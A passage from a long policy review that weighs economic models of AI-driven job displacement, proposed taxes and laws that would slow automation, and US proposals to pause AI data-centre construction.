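Displaced workers also need new work that they can do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that between 1940 and 1980 new tasks appeared in much the same kinds of job as existing ones, including skilled factory and office work. After 1980, automation removed mostly production and clerical jobs, while new tasks appeared largely in professional, technical and managerial ones. Labour's share of American national income fell from 58 to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016.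 Even if the new tasks had kept that share steady, few displaced machine operators could have moved into the new work.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technologies into five kinds, shown here with their examples.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
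|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Clip-on sensor that lets a technician read blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Rises or falls |
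| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |

A better tool can lower workers' pay by lowering the price of their work. If electricians work twice as fast and the price of a job halves, their total earnings halve unless customers order more jobs. Only the last kind of technological change in the table is pro-worker without qualification.

Expertise-levelling technology quickly raises the labour market's capacity to adjust, but the jobs it opens to displaced workers may pay poorly. Ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary to know a city's streets, so almost anyone with a car could become a driver without retraining, and many people did. The earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the average American income in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018.

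### Why firms might prefer automation

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may automate even where a tool that extends workers' skills would produce more. Employees whose knowledge is hard to replace can command high pay, and a manager who makes them replaceable keeps more of the profit, even if total output falls. Managers in conflict with a union may want to depend less on its members. The United States also taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying software.

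AI developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading firms already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups make what those firms will buy. Much of the field also regards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can, as its highest goal. Acemoglu and his co-authors admit that their evidence for a shortage of pro-worker tools is anecdotal. They also consider whether such tools are less feasible or less profitable than automation, but doubt that this fully explains the shortage.

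Their examples show that pro-worker tools are possible but provide little evidence about pay. A Schneider Electric system that helps engineers diagnose faulty equipment reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. The clearest success is a voice chatbot that a Chinese delivery app added for couriers with impaired hearing. These couriers' customer ratings had been lower than other couriers', but the gap closed after the chatbot was added.

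They set out nine possible policies. Governments pay for 43 percent of American health care and most schooling, so they could demand tools that support nurses and teachers. To do this well, they would need to employ more AI specialists. They could also fund research and prize contests for AI that works alongside people. Congress could tax spending on workers and on software equally, and stricter antitrust enforcement could make room for AI firms with other business models. Workers could get a formal say in how employers use AI, and legal rights over the expertise that firms record to train it. States could relax licensing rules so that a nurse practitioner with good AI tools could do some of a doctor's work.

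Most of these measures would take years. To show that governments can steer technology, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. That change took up to a decade, whereas Levy Yeyati's faster path takes only 4.4 years. Relaxing licensing requirements, however, could quickly raise adjustment capacity where those requirements keep people out of vacant jobs.

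The proposals also assume that AGI is distant and that most expert work will need human judgement for a long time. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled makes this assumption riskier than it looked in February. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that it would be foolish to treat AGI as certain and ignore the possibility that it does not arrive.

### Two speeds

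The direction and speed of technological change can vary independently. If both rates in the earlier example double, machines take over 4 percent of people's tasks each year and new tasks add 6 percent. Labour's share still settles at 60 percent, but firms displace 4 percent of workers a year instead of 2. Levy Yeyati's central value for adjustment capacity is about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. At that capacity, everyone displaced in the slower economy could find a new job, but in the faster one the number of displaced workers looking for work would grow until enough of them gave up.

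New tasks may also arrive later than the job losses. The February version of Levy Yeyati's paper includes an extension in which new tasks follow their own S-shaped curve. Wages in the jobs that displaced workers move into depend on the number of tasks there compared with the number of workers:

wage = (tasks / workers)^(1/σ)

The parameter σ (sigma), set here at 1.5, measures how easily the jobs that displaced workers move into can absorb them. If those jobs start with 65 workers and 65 tasks, and 20 displaced workers join, wages fall by 16 percent. Ten new tasks would limit the fall to 8 percent, and twenty would prevent it.

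In this model, when the economy creates new tasks faster, fewer workers leave the labour force permanently and the best speed for adopting AI rises. The number of new tasks also matters. If the economy will create only ten, wages end up 8 percent lower even if it creates them all immediately. An unlimited supply of new tasks would still leave some workers waiting to retrain, because it does not add training places.

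The next table shows how far new tasks can fall behind those lost to AI. It assumes that AI takes over tasks along Levy Yeyati's faster path and that new tasks arrive along his slower one until they have replaced all the tasks lost. Figures are percentages of the workforce.

| Year | Work automated since the start | New work created | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 8.1 | 21.4 |
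| 10 | 31.5 | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 3.2 |

By year 5, more than a fifth of the workforce would have to find work in existing occupations, wait for new jobs or give up looking, though the economy eventually creates enough work for everyone. If jobs were created as fast as they were displaced, the gap would be zero throughout. The two speeds may be linked in practice, since profits from automation can pay for new products. Levy Yeyati leaves that possibility to later work.

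Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, simulate a related delay. In their model, AI makes existing products cheaper to produce and new products easier to start, but firms need time to expand. A sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours of work by 4.6 percent at once. When the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after roughly seven years. If firms could expand instantly, automation would not reduce total hours.

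American data from the spread of computers fit this sequence. From 1982 to 1998, new firms added an average of about 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about one million. In industries more exposed to automation, older firms had already fallen behind by 1982. Hiring by newer firms seems to have made up some of the loss by 1998, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this. Esposito and Zhang find no link between AI exposure and job creation or destruction up to early 2026. They note that their model predicts this result at the observed pace of adoption, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

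### Automation and capital in a race

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines approach the ability to do everything. The model has no new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI recombines mental functions people already used, such as reading, judging and planning, so AI that can perform those functions can also do the job. Wages can instead keep rising through growth in capital (machines, buildings and computers), which makes each worker's remaining tasks more valuable.

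Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. The table applies their formulas from that point to show how wages change if the capital stock stays the same, and how much capital would keep wages level.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with no extra capital | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 percent | 100 | 100 |
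| 70 percent | 83 | 120 |
| 80 percent | 44 | 175 |
| 90 percent | 36 | 354 |

The faster automation spreads, the faster capital has to grow to stop wages falling. If automation rises from 61 to 80 percent of tasks over twenty years, capital has to grow by 2.8 percent a year. If the same rise takes five years, capital has to grow by 11.9 percent a year. This danger is separate from congestion. Without that growth, wages would fall even if every displaced worker found a new job on the same day, because too many people would be sharing the remaining tasks.

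In the long run, wages in the model depend on the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With Korinek and Suh's values, wages grow faster as this rate rises to 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, they collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work and stay there. The upper threshold equals the long-run growth rate of capital, and 18 percent is far above any rate rich countries have seen. If capital could grow by only 4 percent a year, the thresholds would be 2 and 4 percent.

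"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. If AI can do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves many remaining tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year 9, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

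The fourth scenario is the best argument for cushioning a fast transition, because its bad years end. Retraining would not shorten those years much, since workers lack capital to work with. They would mostly need income. A scarce natural resource makes the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a one-tenth share in production, wages peak after about ten years and fall back to the machine level after 25, even at the 1 percent pace.

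### If AI can do nearly everything

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall once AI can do every task, however much people save or invest. Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about pay for the same case in *We Won't be Missed*. He expects a person's wage to settle at no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If AI can do an accountant's work with $12 of computing an hour, no firm will pay her more than $12. He also expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero as computing power grows, with most income going to its owners.

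But Restrepo proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old pay. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, today's wages depend partly on plentiful machines, and a zone without AI would have to bid for those machines against firms that could use them more profitably. The economy in their model still becomes richer overall, so whether workers lose depends on who owns the capital.

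Retraining would help workers little in this case. A course raises pay only if the new skill costs more to replace with computing than the old one. If wages collapse after three years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, a trainee who needs longer than that to earn back the pay she gave up to train will never recover it.

New tasks may not last either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which AI learns from the data that work produces. When different tasks are needed together, firms do more of the work that machines do badly, which helps wages for a while. But that work also generates the data machines need to learn it, so wages stagnate in the long run. In such an economy, a policy that created many new human tasks would only delay this stagnation, perhaps for a long time, unless workers could control how their data is used, as Acemoglu and colleagues propose.

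The path to this limit could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the bottleneck, Restrepo expects firms to automate each kind of work gradually and wages to adjust without sudden jumps. If the bottleneck is discovering the right algorithms, firms automate a kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and pay in that occupation may fall suddenly. Workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do would earn large premiums. Insurance against these risks would be valuable in the abrupt case, even if everyone's skills eventually lost their scarcity.

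### When speed matters most

Speed is the main variable when the economy will eventually have enough jobs for displaced workers, but firms displace them faster than they can move into those jobs or faster than new jobs appear. The gap table shows such a case, and Korinek and Suh's temporary collapse is another. Slowing adoption or raising the labour market's capacity to adjust could then prevent losses that are unnecessary in the long run.

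The direction of technological change matters more when displacement is slow. Workers' losses were modest in the Swedish declines, which ran at about one percent a year. At that pace, it matters more to workers whether their new jobs are better or worse than their old ones, which depends on whether technology is creating skilled tasks or making existing skills less valuable.

When automation is nearly complete, the amount of work that machines can do matters more than both. A slower pace would still give workers years of higher pay, but it would not change the level that wages eventually reach. Support for workers would then have to come from a share of capital income, for example through a universal income or public ownership of computing power, both of which Restrepo mentions.

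An economy could pass through more than one of these situations. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects a first phase of ordinary automation, in which displaced workers can find other jobs, followed perhaps five years later (the interval is a guess) by AI firms that outcompete people in most fields. He argues that retraining and wage insurance are worth having in the first phase even for people who expect the second. If the first phase went well, the more alarming forecasts would seem to have been wrong, which could leave governments unprepared when the jobs that displaced workers had moved into began to disappear.

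## Whether firms automate too fast, and policies that slow adoption

Firms decide how quickly AI replaces workers, and the fourth premise is that they do not bear the full cost of their speed. For example, Levy Yeyati shows that because firms ignore congestion, they can profit from automating early when society would gain if they waited. Other economists find that automation can be too fast even without congestion, because displaced workers spend less when they lose their pay, take many years to move, or cannot borrow.

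### Workers who cannot borrow

Suppose automation cuts a worker's pay from $40,000 to $20,000, and after five years she will be back at $40,000 in a new occupation. No bank will lend against her future pay, so she halves her spending. An extra dollar might be worth four times as much to her now as it will be when her pay has recovered. If she also discounts the future at 5 percent a year, she would give up about $5 in five years to have $1 today. A firm that can borrow at 5 percent would give up only $1.28.

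Automation usually costs money at first and pays off later, once the workers it replaced are producing something else. Firms weigh the early costs against the later gains at the market rate of interest, but they ignore that automating lowers displaced workers' pay in the years when those workers most need money. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms therefore automate too fast.

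Most arguments for taxing automation accept some loss of output for the sake of equality. Beraja and Zorzi exclude that motive by weighting people's welfare so that the government would not intervene in an efficient economy. They still find that the government should slow automation while workers are moving to new jobs. In the simple version of their model, combining a tax on automation with job-market programmes makes displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

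They also built a larger version that matches the path of American wages since 1980 and includes savings, unemployment benefits and income tax. Left alone, firms in this version complete half of the automation in 16 years. At the best pace, this would take 22. The tax that produces this pace starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It benefits displaced workers as much as a permanent 0.80 percent rise in their spending would. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

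Overall, welfare rises by 0.20 percent, which is worth $120 a year to a household that spends $60,000. Beraja and Zorzi reported a gain of 4 percent in the 2022 version of the paper, so the estimate is uncertain and evidently depends heavily on how they set up the model.

The case for the tax also assumes that the government can't give displaced workers enough money to keep up their spending. If it could, firms' choices would be efficient and there would be no reason to slow them. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help her as much as the tax does. That is twice the usual limit on American wage insurance payments, and the total would be orders of magnitude above the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The case for the tax is weaker for well-paid professionals, who often have savings to live on. When they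 assumed that workers had less money at hand, Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing automation.

### Workers who take decades to move

In *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024), a worker who competes with a machine can earn no more than the machine costs to use. As machines get cheaper, her pay falls until she moves to other work. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises her pay by about 10 percent until she moves. The tax also makes production less efficient, but a small tax does very little damage because it stops only the uses of the machine that were barely profitable.

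Lehr and Restrepo derive a formula for the best tax. Its main part is:

tax = (pay of workers still in affected jobs ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers) × (percentage fall in their pay when firms use 1 percent more of the technology)

Another term covers other workers, whose pay the technology raises. The extra value of a dollar is larger the more affected workers have had to cut their spending.

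For example, suppose affected workers earn $100 billion and firms spend $200 billion on the technology. If a dollar is worth 40 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and their pay falls by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in the technology's use, the best tax is (100/200) × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 percent. Ten years later, 37 percent of the workers may have left and firms may be spending twice as much. If nothing else has changed, the best tax is then about 2.5 percent. It reaches zero when nobody is left in the affected jobs, because it no longer raises the pay of anyone it was meant to help.

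Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, starting in 1986, and to competition from Chinese imports, starting in 1991. The ranges in the table come from different assumptions about whether workers can borrow and whether they can share the risk of being among the last to move.

| | Routine automation | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
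| Workers leaving affected jobs for other work each year | 2.7 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Best tax at the start | 7 to 16 percent | 6 to 15 percent |
| Lowest estimate of the tax later on | 2.5 percent by 2010 | 2 percent by 2005 |
| Welfare of affected workers without the tax | down 1 to 3 percent | down 10 to 12 percent |
| Change for affected workers from the tax | up 2 to 4 points | up 1 to 3 points |
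| Welfare of other workers without the tax | up 8 percent | up 0.6 percent |
| Change for other workers from the tax | down 1 to 2 points | down 0.01 to 0.05 points |

Workers move very slowly in both cases. Even if another 2 percent of the affected workers retire each year and newcomers choose other occupations, 63 percent of workers in routine jobs are still in them after ten years. Lehr and Restrepo inferred this pace from the fact that people who started in routine jobs bore about 70 percent of the fall in those jobs' relative pay over two decades. If AI eliminates jobs outright, workers might have to move sooner, and the estimates would fit less well.

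The lowest tax in each range applies when workers can borrow freely and share all the risk, so the case for it depends on a value judgement rather than on workers having trouble borrowing. The judgement is that an extra dollar matters more to someone whose pay has fallen than to someone whose pay has risen. Someone who cared only about total income would not want this tax.

When workers can save, the best policy blocks the technology almost completely for the first four or five years. This has the same effect as announcing it in advance, which gives people time to save and look for other work. The two economists also compared the speed of change with the speed of adjustment in Colombia, much as Polanyi did for enclosure. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 percent between 1990 and 1992. They estimate that about 3 percent of workers in the protected industries moved each year, and that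 Colombia should still have had a quarter of its original protection in 2000. Workers would have had to move at 20 percent a year to justify the speed of the actual reform.

Lehr and Restrepo also find that a tax has limits, because raising pay in shrinking jobs gives workers less reason to leave them. If workers respond strongly to pay, the tax should fall faster, and in some cases the government should be subsidising the technology by 2020 to encourage them to move. Help that reached only the affected workers would make the tax unnecessary, but it is hard to deliver. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of pay that workers lost to import competition.

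A tax on using a technology also raises money that the government can hand back and leaves the most valuable uses in place, whereas slower progress in the technology raises no money and makes every use less productive. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if routine automation had advanced at half its actual rate, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax on automation. For Chinese imports, the loss would have been 0.05 percent. These results support slowing adoption and count against pausing development, at least where the harm is lost pay.

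### Customers who lose their pay

One argument that firms automate too fast is that most of the resulting loss in sales falls on their rivals. For example, a firm that pays $100 in wages for a task that AI can do for $30 saves $70 by automating. If the displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 of sales. With ten equal firms in the market, the one that automated loses $3.50 and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

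*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds a model on this reasoning. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so a firm stops when setting up the AI for one more task would cost as much as the firm would gain. Firms deciding together would automate until that cost reached $35, which is the $70 saving less all the lost sales. Each of the ten firms acting alone continues until it reaches $66.50 and automates 1.9 times as much, and with a very large number of firms the ratio is two. Owners and workers both end up worse off than if every firm had held back, yet no firm gains by holding back alone. More competition makes the problem worse, and so does better AI, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals.

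The result depends on the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. The table varies only this share and assumes many firms.

| Lost pay that workers recover | Sales lost per automated task | Automation compared with the best level for all firms | Best tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $50 | 3.5 times | $50 |
| 30 percent | $35 | 2.0 times | $35 |
| 70 percent | $15 | 1.3 times | $15 |
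| 100 percent | $0 | the same | none |
| 130 percent | gain of $15 | 0.8 times | subsidy of $15 |

In the last row, displaced workers move to better-paid jobs and spend more. Each firm's automation then increases its rivals' sales, but the firm earns nothing from those sales, so firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is possible, since building data centres is creating skilled jobs. However, they expect most economies to be in the upper rows because workers displaced in the past suffered lasting losses.

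But those losses were much smaller than the 70 percent in their example. The American men whom Davis and von Wachter studied lost about 12 percent of their expected earnings over twenty years. If workers displaced by AI lost the same share, the industry would lose $6 of sales per task and firms would automate only about 9 percent too much. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was above 8 percent lost about 20 percent, which would raise the excess to about 17 percent. Automation may do more lasting harm than past layoffs did, but firms would automate twice as much as they should only if the losses were far heavier than the evidence shows.

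The model also covers a single industry in a single period, and in it, owners spend none of their profits on that industry's products. When setting up AI costs nothing, the distortion disappears if owners spend at least half of their savings on those products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a whole economy would do worse than one industry, because layoffs in each industry would reduce sales in the others. But the model leaves out two effects that could offset this. Money that owners do not spend in one industry may be spent in another or invested, and a central bank can cut interest rates when total spending falls. The model's distinctive prediction is that profits will fall during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that too few workers have lost their jobs so far to test it.

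In this model, retraining and wage insurance reduce excess automation because they raise the share of lost pay that workers recover. A universal basic income, which pays everybody the same amount, does not change what a firm gains from automating one more task, and neither does a tax on profits. Only a tax on each automated task removes the excess completely, but the tax can be smaller when workers recover more of their lost pay.

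### Taxes that favour machines

Taxes give American firms another reason to automate too much. If a firm pays $100 for a task and the worker keeps $70 after tax, the firm will buy software that does the task for $90, even though the worker would do it for $70. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment was about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

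In this model, the best automation tax is 10.15 percent if other taxes stay unchanged, so firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent. Taxing labour at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent, with no automation tax, would do better, raising employment by 4.02 percent. These results concern how far firms automate more than how fast, and they support a lasting change in the tax code, whereas the other models' results support a temporary tax.

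### Why the best tax may be small or brief

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT study how much a government should tax new technology to reduce lasting inequality between people who started out unequal. According to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*, they put the best tax, given current American income taxes, at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for imports. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, they also find that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows, and that technological progress is always welcome even when governments have few tools for sharing its gains.

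Lehr and Restrepo report that the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that the best robot tax is positive while the affected generation is at work and zero once it has retired. This supports slowing adoption for a time, but not protecting people who enter the workforce after the change. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) differs on timing, finding that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile only when office workers start to consider manual jobs. The paper adds that this could happen soon.

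All the computed taxes are based on older technologies that improved more slowly than AI might. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the savings from automating routine work built up to 30 percent over 21 years, or about 1.4 points a year, so a 10 percent tax cancels roughly seven years of progress. If the cost of using AI for a task fell by 30 percent a year, the same tax would cancel about three months. Nor would the tax deter a firm from replacing $100 of wages with $30 of AI, since the AI would still cost only $33. Slowing adoption as much as is optimal in the models might require a much higher rate, and nobody has worked out the best rate for AI.

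Delaying adoption also reduces output. If AI will eventually make the economy 10 percent more productive, and firms complete a constant share of the remaining change each year, then taking 22 years instead of 16 to complete the first half means losing output with a present value of about 15 percent of one year's output, at a 5 percent discount rate. This is before allowing for the investment that firms postpone. Adoption may already be too slow without policies that delay it, because early users of a new technology often teach later ones how to use it and earn nothing for this. Lehr and Restrepo leave out such learning, and note that their tax would have to be set against any subsidy that it justifies.

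A government that taxed automation would also have to decide what counts as automation. An industrial robot is easy to identify, but the same AI subscription might write letters that a clerk used to write and help a nurse keep better notes. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax in 1996 was 4.5 percent on technology that replaces clerks and 6.1 percent on technology that replaces production workers, but a tax inspector cannot tell from a software licence whose work the software does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that an inspector could estimate this from payroll and purchasing records. That might work for a firm that dismisses half its staff, but it would miss a new company that never hired anyone.

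Firms can also move the work abroad. If one country taxes AI in call centres, a company there can buy the service from a foreign firm that pays no such tax, and the domestic jobs still disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose coordination between countries or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon. Such a charge would be harder to collect on phone services than on goods such as steel. Hospitals, schools and other services that have to be near their customers are harder to move abroad.

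### Laws that slow automation

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) uses the word "brakes" for measures that slow automation to give people time to adjust, without discouraging the use of AI in general. American states have passed a few, mostly in health care, education and creative work. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced copies of its laws. Bills in other states would protect media workers, teachers and truck drivers. The contract that Hollywood screenwriters won after their 2023 strike also limits the use of AI.

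A ban of this kind slows displacement in the jobs it covers. A human-in-the-loop law, which requires a person to make or approve a sensitive decision, slows it less. California passed the best-known one in 2024, and both Democratic- and Republican-leaning states have followed with rules on decisions such as whether an insurer will pay for treatment. These laws mainly protect patients and the public, and their effect on jobs depends on how long the human check takes. If ten examiners each handle 20 claims a day, and an AI system prepares the files so that one person can approve 100, the law preserves two of the ten jobs. If a proper check limits each person to 40 a day, it preserves five.

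Other proposals would make replacing workers more expensive. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies, and several public figures have suggested taxing tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure usage. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax nearly a decade ago, partly to slow automation and partly to pay for retraining. Some governments have already made modest changes. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles.

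A token tax is easier to collect than a tax on replacement, but it applies to all of a firm's AI use, whether or not that use replaces workers. A firm could pay more tax on a programmer who keeps her job and runs AI systems all day than on a small customer service program that has replaced three people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such proposals, finds that research has focused on tax revenue and on who gets the gains from AI, and has not systematically matched each tax to the harm it should reduce. A government needs a broad and permanent tax to replace lost payroll tax, but to slow displacement it needs a tax aimed at replacement, which should fall as workers move to other jobs.

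A government could also limit how many people a firm may lay off each year. Suppose a firm wants to halve its staff of 1,000, of whom 8 percent leave each year anyway. Without a limit, it would lay off about 420 people in the first year. If it could lay off no more than 5 percent of its staff a year, it would take five years to reach 500 and lay off about 190 in total. But it would hire nobody in those five years, so the limit would shift much of the burden to people looking for a first job. Firms might also be reluctant to hire people they could not later dismiss. New companies built around AI would escape the limit and could take the older firm's customers.

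### Laws that only reveal it

Requiring firms to report or announce job losses does much less to change the pace. American law generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If every firm in a two-year wave of automation gives 60 days' notice, the layoffs start two months later but happen just as fast. Notice still helps workers by letting them start looking for new work earlier, as in Sweden.

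The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, and similar state bills would make employers disclose layoffs due to AI. Some states are also considering rules requiring employers to assess the effects of automation before introducing it. An assessment might delay a project by some weeks and give staff a chance to object, but the firm could then go ahead. The table below sorts the measures by their likely effect.

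| Measure | Effect on the pace of displacement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in a named occupation | Slows it | Covers few occupations |
| Human-in-the-loop law | Slows it somewhat | One person may approve the work of many |
| Tax on firms that replace workers | Slows it if high enough | Hard to prove replacement |
| Tax on tokens | Slows it if high enough | Also falls on AI that helps workers |
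| Limit on mass layoffs | Slows it at existing firms | Reduces hiring and spares new rivals |
| Automation impact assessment | Mostly reveals it | The firm can go ahead anyway |
| Layoff notice | Postpones each layoff briefly | Leaves the yearly number unchanged |
| Disclosure of AI layoffs | Reveals it | Misses people whom firms never hire |

Disclosure may nevertheless have to come first. A tax on replacing workers with AI needs records of which firms replaced which workers, and a government cannot tell whether displacement exceeds what the labour market can absorb unless someone counts it. The records would be imperfect, though, and a tax would give employers more reason to hide AI's part in a layoff.

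Existing policies that slow adoption also fail to protect the workers who most need time to adjust. State laws cover teachers, therapists and creative workers, but Manning and Aguirre found that workers with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Collective bargaining is unlikely to protect these workers either. Brookings reports that just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that membership is lowest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

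The laws also differ from the economic models in how long the protection lasts. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, the tax fades as people leave the affected jobs. A ban on AI therapists continues until legislators repeal it, even after everyone it was meant to protect has retired, and patients might still be missing out on cheaper or quicker help. A ten-year limit on the ban would avoid this problem. If 8 percent of the staff left each year, 57 percent of the original staff would have left by the time the ban expired, so far fewer people would then need new work.

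## Halting AI research compared with helping workers adjust

Taxes on automation and limits on layoffs take effect when an employer wants to replace workers. A government could also intervene earlier, by stopping laboratories from developing more capable models or companies from building the data centres that train and run them. The argument's fifth premise is that increasing labour markets' capacity to adjust is a better remedy for job loss than halting research.

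### What each kind of halt would stop

Suppose an insurer is replacing half of its claims staff with an AI system. If laboratories stopped training more capable models, the insurer would keep using the system it has. If companies stopped building data centres, it would still use the system but would have to bid against other users for limited computing power. Only a rule on the insurer's own use of AI would protect the claims staff directly.

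| What a government stops | What continues | Likely effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable models | Use of existing models | Limits how much work AI can eventually do |
| Construction of data centres | Research and use on existing computers | Makes research and use more expensive |
| Replacement of workers by employers | Research, and AI that helps workers | Slows job losses directly |

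A shortage of computing power would protect jobs unevenly. Suppose AI does a task for $30 that costs a firm $100 in wages, and a student pays $30 for AI tutoring that is worth $40 to her. If the price of computing doubles, the firm still automates the task, but the student gives up the tutoring. A shortage would affect wages more if AI could do nearly everything. Restrepo expects that a worker could then earn at most what it would cost to replace her with computing power, so a shortage that doubled this cost would also double the most she could earn.

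Stopping data centre construction would also eliminate jobs in the short run. Brookings notes that building data centres has created many engineering and construction jobs. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* that when a podcast interviewer told Senator Bernie Sanders that stopping all data centres would cause an immediate recession, he replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much. Nobody knows whether a recession would follow. If one did, it would add to the crowding that a halt for the sake of jobs is meant to prevent, and workers laid off in recessions lose about twice as much as those laid off in good years.

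### Who wants a halt, and for what reason

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is the best-known advocate of a halt in Congress. At first he relied heavily on the threat to jobs. In October 2025 his committee staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Axios reported in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) that the staff based the analysis on ChatGPT. Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, mocked the use of ChatGPT and found serious problems with the report and the robot tax it proposed.

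In a television interview that winter, Sanders asked how people without jobs would get an income to feed their families, as Bowden recounts in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. On a later visit to California, he called for a moratorium on new data centres to "slow down the revolution", according to *‘Slow this thing down’*.

In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that include policies to prevent job displacement due to AI. Those laws would also have to meet conditions on federal approval of AI products before release, electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Existing data centres could keep running, so the bill would limit the growth of computing power without stopping research or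 use.

The condition on jobs is vague. A modest retraining fund might satisfy it, or perhaps only a ban on replacing workers with AI would. Ocasio-Cortez said in support of the bill that AI had caused more than 54,000 American layoffs in the previous year, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. Even if that count is right, it is a tiny share of all layoffs, which number in the millions every quarter. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Restrictions have had more success locally. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. That does little to protect a bookkeeper's job in New York, because the software that could do her work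 can run in another state.

Sanders's case for pausing AI development rests mainly on safety. In a letter that did not mention jobs, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, saying that their models had escaped control and that scientists had used AI to create new viruses. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In a Senate speech on 1 December he listed job security among the things AI threatens, but his greatest concern was that AI could escape human control (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

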